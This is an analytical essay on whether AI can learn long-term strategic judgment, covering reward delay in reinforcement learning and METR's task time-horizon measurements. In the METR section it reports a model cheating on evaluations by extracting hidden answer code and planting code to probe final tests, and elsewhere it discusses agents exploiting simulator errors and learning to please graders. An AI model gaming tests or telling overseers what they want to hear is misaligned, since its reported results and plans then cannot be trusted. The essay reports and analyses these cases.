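Suppose an agent receives a single reward at the end of a task, 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it didn't, and each action has a 1% chance of being a mistake it can't recover from. If the task takes 100 actions, the agent gets through all of them with a probability of 0.99^100, or 37%, so it sees plenty of successes and can learn from them. If the task takes 1,000 actions, the probability is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. Almost every attempt then ends in a reward of 0, from which the agent can tell that something went wrong but not where.

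Even when an attempt succeeds, it is hard to tell which actions helped, a problem known as credit assignment. If the attempt took 1,000 actions, the simplest training methods make all of them more likely, including the useless ones. The useful actions stand out only over many attempts, because they turn up more often in successes than in failures.

Now suppose the agent can check its work every 100 steps and, if the check fails, retry from the previous check. Each segment succeeds 37% of the time, so it takes 2.7 tries on average, and all ten segments take about 27 tries. The table gives the expected effort for a 1,000-step task with different gaps between checks, assuming the agent discovers a mistake only at the next check.

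| Steps between checks | Chance that a segment succeeds | Segment attempts needed | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (only at the end) | 0.004% | 23,164 | 23 million |
| 500 | 0.66% | 304 | 152,000 |
| 100 | 37% | 27 | 2,700 |
| 10 | 90% | 111 | 1,100 |

If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, a task of H steps with a check every k steps takes about (H/k)·(1/0.99)^k attempts at the segments between checks. This number grows exponentially with the gap between checks, but only in proportion to the length of the task. A long project with frequent checks can therefore be much easier to learn than a shorter one with none.

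The checks have to be reliable. If they pass one failed segment in ten, only about a fifth of completed attempts will be free of fatal mistakes. The agent also has to be able to undo a failed segment, which is possible when a programmer can restore yesterday's code but usually not when a company has sold its best division.

### Ways around the delay

Few real tasks come with ready-made checks, so researchers have looked for substitutes. The most important is a value function, which estimates how much reward the agent can expect from its current situation onwards. With a good estimate, the agent can judge an action by whether the estimate rises or falls afterwards. Suppose a company has a 40% chance of leading its market in ten years, and signing a distributor raises the chance to 55%. If the company knew both numbers, it could tell that the contract was a good idea without waiting ten years.

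Temporal-difference learning builds such estimates from experience. When the agent moves from situation s to situation s′, the method changes its estimate V(s) by

α·[r + γ·V(s′) − V(s)],

where r is any reward the agent gets on the way, α sets the size of the correction, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Each estimate moves towards the one for the situation that followed, so knowledge of how the task ends spreads backwards. But the agent has to reach the end many times before the late estimates mean anything, and their errors spread backwards too.

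A listed company's share price is something like a value function, because it reflects what investors expect the company to earn. An AI could study how share prices moved after thousands of acquisition announcements, without waiting to see how the acquisitions turned out. But it would learn only what investors believe about acquisitions, a weakness it would share with forecasting systems that copy market prices.

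Discounting multiplies a reward by γ for every step of delay. This reduces the noise from later events unrelated to the action, but it also hides real long-term effects. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value, and one 1,000 steps away counts for about 1/23,000. Lowering γ isn't feasible when a task is long and rewards are rare, according to *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026), and raising it lets errors accumulate in the value estimates.

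Resets let an agent return to an earlier situation and try something else. Barak and Edelman partly attribute the success of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go, to resets and to the small number of legal moves in board games. An accurate simulator provides unlimited resets. The rules of chess are complete, but anyone building a market simulator has to guess how customers and rivals would respond to things no company has tried. An agent that practises in the simulator may learn to exploit errors in those guesses.

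Developers can also reward intermediate steps, such as winning customers, if they know which steps matter. An agent rewarded for market share might sell at a loss indefinitely. Barak and Edelman observe that a great chief executive's gut feeling is often about which measure to prioritize, such as user experience over short-term profit. In reinforcement learning terms, that executive is choosing the intermediate rewards, so this remedy still depends on someone's strategic judgment.

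### How AlphaZero and OpenAI Five learned

Game-playing systems show what these methods can do under good conditions. A chess game lasts about 80 moves, counting both sides, and AlphaZero received a reward only at the end. Silver and colleagues (2018) reported that it played 44 million games against itself in nine hours of training. It learned a value function that estimated the result from any position, and before each move it used the exact rules to search through possible continuations. Playing against itself also kept success from being too rare, because its opponent was always as good as it was. A beginner who plays only grandmasters always loses and learns little from the result.

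OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in 2019, had to learn from much longer games, typically about 45 minutes or some 20,000 decision steps. OpenAI added rewards for intermediate achievements, such as collecting gold and killing opponents. In a 2018 training run, it raised the discount factor γ until a reward lost half its weight for every five minutes of delay. By OpenAI's count, the system had played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota, or about 500 million games, by the time of the championship match. Playing that many games one after another would take five billion years if each lasted ten years, like a corporate strategy.

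Agents trained from scratch still need a great deal of practice. In *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, Cornelisse (2026) trained an agent for 20 billion steps on Craftax, a game of survival and dungeon fighting, and it reached 71% of the maximum score.

These amounts of experience are enormous, but they don't grow exponentially with the length of the game. A game of Dota has about 250 times as many steps as a game of chess. If every few extra steps had doubled the experience needed, no amount of computing would have been enough to learn Dota.

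### Is the difficulty always exponential?

Some problems are exponentially hard for some ways of learning, but no theorem shows that this is true of every long task. Barak and Edelman wrote only that the training signal "may" shrink exponentially.

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a puzzle about a diver. The diver starts at the top left of an N-by-N grid, and each move leads down one row and either left or right. A chest in the bottom right corner contains either treasure or a bomb. The diver can reach it only by going right every time, and each of those moves carries a small penalty. Two buttons control the diver, and the one that means "right" can differ from cell to cell.

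A diver who presses buttons at random needs about 2^N dives on average to reach the chest, or about a quadrillion with 50 rows. A diver who goes only where the expected reward is positive never tries, because the route carries a penalty and the chest is as likely to hold a bomb as treasure. But a diver who remembers what each button did, and keeps heading right to find out what the chest contains, learns about at least one new cell on every dive and reaches the chest within 50 dives. The number of dives no longer grows exponentially, even though the task is just as long and the reward just as delayed. This strategy requires accepting a run of small losses to gain information, as a company does when it enters a market partly to find out whether there are any customers.

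Researchers had conjectured that the number of attempts an agent needs must grow at least in proportion to the length of the task. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) proved that it need grow only with powers of the logarithm of the length. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Yang, 2021) then showed that it need not grow with length at all. This is possible because longer attempts also provide more information. Each step shows what one action does in one situation, and the agent can reuse that observation to evaluate any other strategy that would take the same action there.

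The number of possible situations matters much more than the length of the task. In the bound that Wang and colleagues proved, lengthening a task from 100 steps to 10,000 multiplies the number of attempts by at most about eight, but increasing the number of situations tenfold multiplies it by roughly 100,000. The bound from Li and colleagues doesn't depend on length, but it grows exponentially with the number of situations.

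Both proofs assume that the agent always knows which situation it is in, that the rules never change, and that it can start again as often as it needs to. None of these assumptions holds for a company's strategy. Rivals adapt to what the company does, a plan that worked in 2016 may fail in 2026 because the technology has changed, and the company cannot go back and start again. Strategy also involves far too many situations to try them all, since 30 yes-or-no facts about a market allow more than a billion combinations.

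When some information is hidden, the number of attempts an agent needs can again grow exponentially with the length of the task. A chief executive, for example, can't see a rival's plans, or how many of the company's own engineers are thinking of leaving. In the worst cases, the agent's observations reveal nothing useful, as would happen if a company's accounts looked the same whether a new product was thriving or doomed. Most companies get some early evidence, such as how many customers buy again. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) proves that the growth is only polynomial if the observations do enough to distinguish the hidden situations, but its method still needs too much computation for large problems.

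A task's length is thus a poor guide to its difficulty. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) proposes a better measure, the "effective horizon", which is roughly how far ahead an agent has to search to find the best next action if it assumes random play after that. A long task has a short effective horizon if good moves soon look better than bad ones. Nobody can calculate this for a company, because it requires a full description of the environment. But it suggests that a ten-year plan is much easier to learn from if failure would show in the first year than if it would stay hidden until year nine.

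This theory suggests that an AI couldn't learn strategy from scratch by running companies, because nobody could supply enough repetitions of similar enough situations. It doesn't rule out using reinforcement learning for long tasks in general. And an AI chief executive would probably start as a language model already trained on a lot of text about companies.

### What a language model learns from one result

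In pre-training, developers train a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text. They later use reinforcement learning to improve its performance on tasks. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, compares how much information the two stages provide. Each token in pre-training provides about 3 bits for most of the process. In reinforcement learning on a pass-or-fail task, the model gets at most one bit per attempt, however long the attempt is. Ord estimated that attempts at hard reasoning problems ran to more than 10,000 tokens, and that the longest agent tasks might take a million. At those lengths, reinforcement learning would provide about 30,000 to 3 million times less information per token than pre-training.

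A success-or-failure result carries at most one bit, and only when the model succeeds about half the time. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, the result carries 0.08 bits on average, because failure is expected. At 1 success in 23,000, it carries less than a thousandth of a bit on average. Ord quotes Steve Newman's remark that one bit a month would be a slow way to learn to manage month-long projects. A corporate strategy might yield only one bit in a decade.

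These figures are only ceilings, and Ord says the argument may be much weaker than it first appears. Partial marks could provide more than one bit, and learning whether you succeeded is more useful than learning the exact wording of a hasty internet comment. Reinforcement learning has also worked far better in practice than the comparison might suggest. Ord's best guess is that it makes models very good at the kinds of task they practise but improves their general ability less than pre-training did. If so, practice on code and proofs may do little to improve a model's judgment about mergers.

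More computing power makes up for some of the inefficiency. Ord estimated in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that developers need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much computation when the model is answering. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) counters that the data behind such estimates is thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast. But extra computing power only allows more attempts at tasks like coding, and doesn't shorten the wait for the results of a merger.

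A reward also fails to separate what caused a success from what merely came with it. In a simple experiment in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the reward depended on a hidden quality of each action, and the researchers gave the actions a separate trait correlated with that quality. Training made the trait more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a way to measure the pressures that spread such traits. Developers can run thousands of attempts and vary the conditions, but with only a handful of ten-year results, neither an AI nor a business school could easily separate the effect of a founder's good decisions from that of the founder's habit of shouting in meetings.

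### From short tasks to long ones

A model might avoid much of this difficulty by learning on short tasks and applying its skills to long ones. Reliability, for example, carries over. An agent that makes a fatal mistake once in 100 steps has an even chance of completing 69 steps, while one that does so once in 1,000 steps has an even chance of completing 693. If the first agent could repair half of these mistakes before they ended the task, it would complete a 1,000-step task once in 150 attempts instead of once in 23,000. Improvements like these may explain much of the growth in METR's time horizons without any learning from distant results.

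Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues (2025) gave language models a plan and all the knowledge they needed, so the models only had to carry it out. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when their input included their earlier ones. Earlier mistakes had much less of this effect on models that reasoned before answering. When a model has learned by copying experts, a mistake can also put it in a situation the experts never faced. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that the resulting losses can grow with the square of the task's length. An AI that had learned mainly from accounts of well-run companies might therefore perform worst after its own errors had put a company in trouble.

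Planning skill can also carry over, at least in some settings. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that an agent can learn to reach distant goals by practising on nearby ones, and describes algorithms that do so in complex simulated environments. Similarly, someone who knows how long each local road takes can work out a route across a country. But the agents in these experiments are given their goals, while a strategist has to decide which goal is worth pursuing in a market that may have changed by the time the company reaches it.

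*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* identifies an obstacle to this kind of transfer. When a goal is far away, the best next action depends very little on which goal it is. A driver leaving London takes much the same roads at first whether going to Glasgow or Edinburgh. An agent that learns from such journeys finds little connection between goals and actions, and begins to respond to irrelevant features of its surroundings. Records of managers' daily work would probably also reveal little about their ten-year aims.

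Training on many kinds of task might produce more general skills, but perhaps the wrong ones. *Physics of RL*, which uses a simple mathematical model, suggests that more varied training makes an AI more likely to reason about how to get its reward. Working out what a grader will reward helps on almost every short task. In a company, though, the only grader for the first few years is a board that can't yet see the results, so an AI with this habit might learn to propose plans that sound good to the directors.

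### People have even fewer trials

The best reply to Barak and Edelman's training argument is that people face the same problem with much less practice. Showing with the usual statistical confidence that someone makes the right choice 60% of the time, rather than 50%, takes around 150 decisions, or about 150 years for a chief executive who makes one major decision a year.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying the errors of confident people, while Gary Klein studied the skill of firefighters and nurses. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that expert intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must contain regularities that make it reasonably predictable, and the expert must have had a long opportunity to learn them from feedback. A fire commander who misjudges a burning building often finds out within minutes. But Kahneman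 and Klein thought long-term political events and the future prices of individual shares were too unpredictable for anyone to develop real skill at forecasting them. They also warned that people can feel just as confident when their intuitions have no basis.

Kahneman and Klein did not require certainty for intuition to be skilled. In poker and in war, good moves reliably improve the odds even though luck affects the result. Corporate strategy may be similar, but executives have far fewer chances to learn from it than a serious poker player, who sees many thousands of hands. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a physician who became known for spotting typhoid early by feeling patients' tongues, but was infecting them with unwashed hands. Similarly, a board that cuts a division's budget because it expects the division to fail may help cause the failure and then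 trust its own foresight more. By these standards, an executive's intuition is most reliable in work with quick feedback, such as negotiating, and least reliable about where the company should be in ten years.

People can also learn from the experience of others, however. Barak and Edelman argue that humanity owes its achievements more to passing on knowledge than to individual brilliance. In their example, Newton had an advantage over Archimedes because he came later and could build on more of other people's work. In business, bookkeeping, limited liability and independent boards developed over centuries in which many companies failed, and an executive can benefit from them without knowing why they work. A society can therefore learn from far more trials than any of its members could. This learning is imperfect, since companies copy the incidental habits of successful firms along with the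 useful ones.

An automated firm would inherit most of this. It would use the same accounting rules and courts, and its AI would have read much of what people have written about business. Barak and Edelman estimate that a worker reads or hears about 2 million tokens a year, and they expected future models to train on about a trillion, or 500,000 years' worth (they give 5 million, an arithmetic error). They used the comparison to argue that a model will acquire most of its basic abilities in training rather than on the job. A model trained on that much text can also draw on accounts of far more mergers than any executive has seen, which supports Christiano's view that models can learn about long-term planning from text.

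Written accounts leave a lot out. Companies talk more readily about strategies that worked, and executives tend to explain their past decisions in ways that flatter them. Much of what a manager knows about a particular factory, customer or colleague is never written down. Someone with 20 years in an industry has this kind of knowledge, while a model has only what people have recorded and given to it. Unwritten knowledge is a more plausible source of a human edge than any special ability to learn from distant outcomes, but that edge will shrink as companies record more of their meetings and let AI systems read their messages.

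AI systems could also end up with more trials than people. Suppose one model advised 10,000 companies, each of which made one major decision a year. Its developers could eventually collect 10,000 results a year, enough to detect differences in the quality of its advice that no executive could detect in a lifetime. Many companies would refuse to share such data, and no two mergers are exactly alike. But even if results took five years to arrive and the original model was obsolete by then, its successors could learn from them.

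## METR's time horizons: how long a task AI can finish

METR's time horizons are the best record of AI models completing increasingly long tasks. In March 2025, the leading model had an even chance of completing a software task that takes a skilled person 50 minutes. By November 2026, the leading models had an even chance of completing one that takes about a working week. If growth continued at that pace for another 20 months, they would have an even chance of completing a project that takes a year. METR measures task length by working time, but a company's strategy is long-term mainly because its results take a long time to appear, so this trend is not enough to conclude that AI will soon be able to set one.

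### How METR turns test results into hours

METR measures the length of a task by timing people who do it. For the original chart, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed professionals on 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The professionals had about five years of relevant experience on average and made over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a few seconds. Finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast.

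METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded at it. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the length is two hours. AI agents attempt each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR ignores how long the AI takes, which is usually much less than a person would need, so a horizon of 12 hours doesn't mean a model works by itself for 12 hours.

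According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a long task must be one coherent piece of work that doesn't easily split into independent parts. Solving a thousand one-hour maths problems counts as repeating a one-hour task. Debugging a complex system is a typical long task, because each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried.

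METR then fits a curve to each model's results. In the form that METR (2026) set out in a note on its modelling choices, the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises. This is the same as saying that the chance of success on a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the length at which p is 0.8, which works out as h·(1/4)^(1/β).

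Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours. The 80% horizon is one eighth of the 50% horizon, so (1/4)^(1/β) = 1/8, and β is 2/3. A 40-hour task is 3.33 times as long as the 50% horizon. Raising 3.33 to the power 2/3 gives 2.23, so the chance of success is 1/(1 + 2.23), or 31%. The table gives the model's chances of success at other task lengths.

| Task length for a person | Predicted chance of success |
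|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 96% |
| 1.5 hours | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 31% |
| 2,000 hours | 3% |

The odds of success decline gradually as tasks get longer. Making a task eight times as long divides them by only four, so a model with a 12-hour horizon will finish some tasks that take a week and fail at some that take ten minutes. The same formula would put its 99% horizon at about 44 seconds. That figure is only a rough extrapolation, because METR estimates that measuring 99% horizons would need around 300 very different tasks at each length and almost no faulty ones. But it shows why a company might refuse to hand over even a short task when a mistake would be very damaging.

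An AI's success rate can also vary widely among tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who learned which tasks it could reliably complete could get a success rate far above 50% from it.

### Estimates from March 2025 to November 2026

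| Model | When METR reported it | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | about 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 16 hours or more |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | 11, 71 or over 270 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

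The rows aren't strictly comparable, because METR changed its set of tasks twice over this period, but they show the trend.

Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By then METR was running short of hard tasks. Most of the tasks behind its original estimates had taken people eight hours or less, according to a progress report (METR, 2026). In January 2026 METR issued a revised set with more long tasks and used it to estimate that the doubling time since 2023 was about 131 days.

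The new tasks soon became too easy as well. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to more than 20, and for Claude Opus 4.6 from 5 hours to 66. The intervals are this wide because a model that passes nearly every task leaves few failures from which to estimate its limit. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Lee (2026) had already suggested in April, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that the chart might soon be obsolete.

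GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem by cheating, which METR detected more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the final tests would check. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours but leaves several of the most informative long tasks without data, so the interval runs from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five working years). METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it thought the model was not far beyond its contemporaries.

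METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presented evidence on public models' ability to do AI research and development. It was published on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that it estimated would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that were more open-ended. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites the technology publication The Information, the main results were that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

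The first and last rows of the table fit that rate. The time horizon grew from 50 minutes to 40 hours in the 20 months between the two reports, which is 5.6 doublings, or one every 3.6 months.

### When would the horizon reach a year?

If the horizon is now 40 hours and doubles every D months, it will reach L hours after

D·log₂(L/40) months.

A person works about 2,000 hours a year, which is 50 times 40 hours, or 5.6 doublings from 40 hours. The forecast therefore in effect assumes that the next 20 months will repeat the last 20. The table compares the new rate with the original paper's, counting from November 2026.

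| 50% horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a working month) | 2.1 | 7 months, mid-2027 | 14 months, early 2028 |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 5.6 | 20 months, mid-2028 | 40 months, early 2030 |
| 10,000 hours (five working years) | 8.0 | 29 months, spring 2029 | 56 months, mid-2031 |

In 2025 Kwa and colleagues expected the horizon to pass a working month between late 2028 and early 2031. Progress since then has been so fast that the horizon would now reach a month before late 2028, even if growth slowed to its earlier rate.

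Errors in today's horizon matter less than errors in its growth rate. If the present horizon were 20 hours instead of 40, every date in the table would be one doubling time later, or three and a half months at the new rate. Requiring 80% reliability would delay the dates more. If the 80% horizon stays at an eighth of the 50% horizon, as in the worked example, it trails by three doublings. Counting from November 2026, AI would then reach 80% reliability on year-long tasks in about 31 months at the new rate and five years at the old one.

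The doubling time could shorten or lengthen. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speedup to AI doing AI research. If that feedback halved the doubling time again, to 1.8 months, a year-long horizon would be ten months away. But the 3.6-month doubling time is a recent rate in a field that developers have worked especially hard on, and a shortage of computing power or suitable training tasks could slow progress.

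Some also argue that horizons must eventually grow faster than exponentially, since an AI that could do everything a person can would have no limit on its time horizon. METR considers this a good argument but has little data on how much faster the growth would be. In one well-known forecasting model, changing the setting for this growth can move the arrival of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

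The time horizon also becomes harder to interpret as it grows. In January 2026 METR pointed out that all its tasks were self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months involves other people. A person on a three-year project hears from a manager every week or so. METR said there was no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon would need the same guidance or none, because none of its tasks involved repeated exchanges with a person. This is a large gap for a company deciding whether it still needs a human in charge, because only an AI that can work without weekly correction could serve as chief executive.

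### Which numbers survive the criticism

METR's chart has drawn a lot of statistical criticism, some of it from METR itself. Most of the criticism concerns how long individual models' horizons are, and much less of it affects the estimate of how fast horizons grow.

The estimate for a strong model depends heavily on the shape of the curve fitted to its results. When METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as if the model had passed every task under 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the model's record was now strictly better. The model had actually failed a few very easy tasks, and the curve could fit those failures only by sloping more gently, which also raised the predicted success rate on very long tasks. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

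The choice of tasks matters even more. When METR removed the publicly available tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop came almost entirely from a handful of machine learning problems on which the model did very well. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on these problems, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. Since removing a few tasks can cut a horizon by 40%, a 20% difference between two models is very weak evidence that one can finish longer tasks.

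The human times are rough too. METR calculated that 80% of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. For tasks without usable timings, it used estimates, 80% of which fall within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest probably include many whose length METR overestimated, just as the top scorers in an exam include many who were lucky. Correcting for this might cut the best models' horizons by around 30%, though METR found that the cut could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

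Another correction would raise METR's estimates. METR leaves out people who tried a task and failed, on the grounds that they often failed for irrelevant reasons. But if someone gives up after ten hours, the task may well take longer than an estimate based only on successful attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. That would raise a 12-hour horizon to between 15 and 18 hours, while METR's correction for noise would lower it to about 8. ErnestScribbler also found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference in speed between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

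The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. If every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles, but the doubling time stays the same. An error affects the trend only if it is larger for long tasks than for short ones, and even then the effect is small because the horizons span such a wide range. Going from one minute to 12 hours takes 9.5 doublings. If METR had overestimated the long tasks by a factor of two and got the short ones right, the true number would be 8.5, and the doubling time would be about 12% longer.

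The same mistake would matter much more over a shorter period. Going from 12 hours to 40 takes only 1.7 doublings, so overestimating the longest tasks by a factor of two would account for more than half of that progress. Tom Cunningham of METR has warned that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so a consistent error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. The new doubling time of 3.6 months also depends on tasks whose lengths METR had to estimate. The long-run finding that horizons double in well under a year is therefore better supported than the claim that the doubling time has fallen from seven months to less than four. ErnestScribbler could not test one other possible bias. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

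*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) questions METR's assumption that every tenfold increase in length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, using the data to estimate how difficulty changes with length. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On all 12 of their measures, their model was better than METR's at predicting results on tasks not used to fit it.

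The corrections are largest for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly GPT-4's generation, and the two methods nearly agree on the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their result matters more for forecasts, because difficulty may not keep rising evenly with task length beyond the longest tasks in their data, which take about 30 hours. If 400-hour tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 40-hour ones, a single new model could push the horizon past 400 hours. If they are much more difficult, for example because they require keeping track of thousands of earlier choices, the horizon could stay below 400 hours for years even if the underlying research does not slow down.

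Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, goes further and argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, whereas one degree Celsius always means the same increase in heat. On this view, whether progress looks exponential depends as much on the choice of scale as on the AI. For example, Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each system without using hours. It rises by about the same amount each time METR's horizon doubles, so progress that is exponential in hours is roughly steady on their score. Businesses still have good reason to care about hours, because they pay people by the hour. But we can't tell from growth in hours alone whether AI's judgment is improving exponentially, steadily or not at all.

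METR bases its task lengths on the times of professionals who come to each task fresh, like new hires or freelancers. When Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors with the people who maintained METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems, and AI performance was in line with the contractors' times. If that ratio held for longer work, a 40-hour task on METR's scale would take someone who knew the project well between two and eight hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a larger gap, calculating that extrapolated METR horizons are 33 to 41 times as long as those for real work inside OpenAI and Google. A chief executive with 20 years at a company has far more background knowledge than a newcomer, so comparing AI with newcomers overstates its relative ability most in the job where the human-led firm keeps a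 person.

### What the trend says about strategy

Suppose a team spends 2,000 hours writing an accounting program that the customer can check in an afternoon. A board spends ten hours deciding to sell the company's shops and trade only online, and may wait five years to learn whether this was wise. Measured by working time, the program is 200 times as long as the board's decision, and ten-hour tasks have been within AI's 50% horizon since early 2026. But METR's chart doesn't show that AI models choose corporate strategies correctly half the time.

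The plan can't be placed on the chart, because METR can calculate a task's length only if it knows which human attempts succeeded. It then needs several independent AI attempts at the same task, each marked as a pass or a fail. For the decision to sell the shops, there would be only one attempt, no agreed pass mark and a five-year wait for the result. By then, horizons would have grown almost 400-fold at the old rate and about 100,000-fold at the new one, so the result would describe a model that companies no longer used.

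Using this trend to predict strategic skill requires assuming that AI gets better at choosing plans in step with its skill at finishing checkable work. We could model this by assuming that a late and uncertain result makes a decision harder by a fixed factor, as if it multiplied the working time. If the factor were 1,000, a ten-hour plan would be as hard for AI as a 10,000-hour program, and at the new rate AI would have an even chance of getting it right by the spring of 2029. If the factor were a million, that would take another ten doublings, or three more years. Under this assumption, delayed feedback could only postpone when AI becomes good at strategy. Barak similarly suggests that the messiness of real work may only divide AI's horizons by a constant.

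METR has some evidence of this kind of constant gap. It found similar exponential trends in several fields other than software, but at different levels. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, while horizons for tasks that require looking at a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa and colleagues also scored their longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as whether the task was novel or its surroundings kept changing. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but they improved at a similar rate on both kinds, with no sign of a plateau. If strategy is like other messy fields, this pattern would suggest that AI will become capable of it too, somewhat later.

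All of this evidence, however, comes from tasks that could be graded soon after the AI finished. Even on those tasks, the time a person needs is sometimes a poor guide to whether AI will succeed. When OpenAI tested models on freelance programming jobs, the price of a job, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, did not correlate with the models' success rate. METR found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success on questions about videos. Working time is probably an even worse guide to the difficulty of strategic decisions. A merger that a board debates for 30 hours may be easier to get right than one it approves in three, if the board spent the extra hours investigating the company it was buying.

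Some evidence also suggests that AI's rate of improvement, and not only its current level, differs between fields. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers, and cautioned that progress on harder-to-check work may not have sped up in the same way. If horizons for checkable work double every 3.6 months while the equivalent for strategy doubles every seven, the ratio between them doubles about every seven and a half months. AI would still improve at strategy, but its lead over people in engineering would grow much faster than any lead in strategy, which would give people a comparative advantage in strategy. In the November update, METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations AI models designed for them were useful. This is consistent with slower improvement at such work, but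 also with equally fast improvement from a lower starting point.

Longer horizons could also help with strategy by shortening the wait for results. Suppose a software company needs a year to build a product and four more to learn whether customers will stay with it. An AI that builds the product in a week cuts the wait from five years to about four. The AI would help more if building caused most of the delay, as it might for a game company that can tell within a month of release whether people are playing. It would hardly help an insurer that has started selling cover for old-age care, because the policies take little time to write and most of the claims won't arrive for decades.

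## Choosing what to research: judgment in AI companies and mathematics

METR's time horizons cover tasks that someone else has chosen. Choosing what to research is a form of strategic judgment, but its results often arrive within weeks or months, much sooner than those of a merger. AI companies also keep records of what their agents do and how often people correct them, so there is better evidence about this kind of judgment than about most others.

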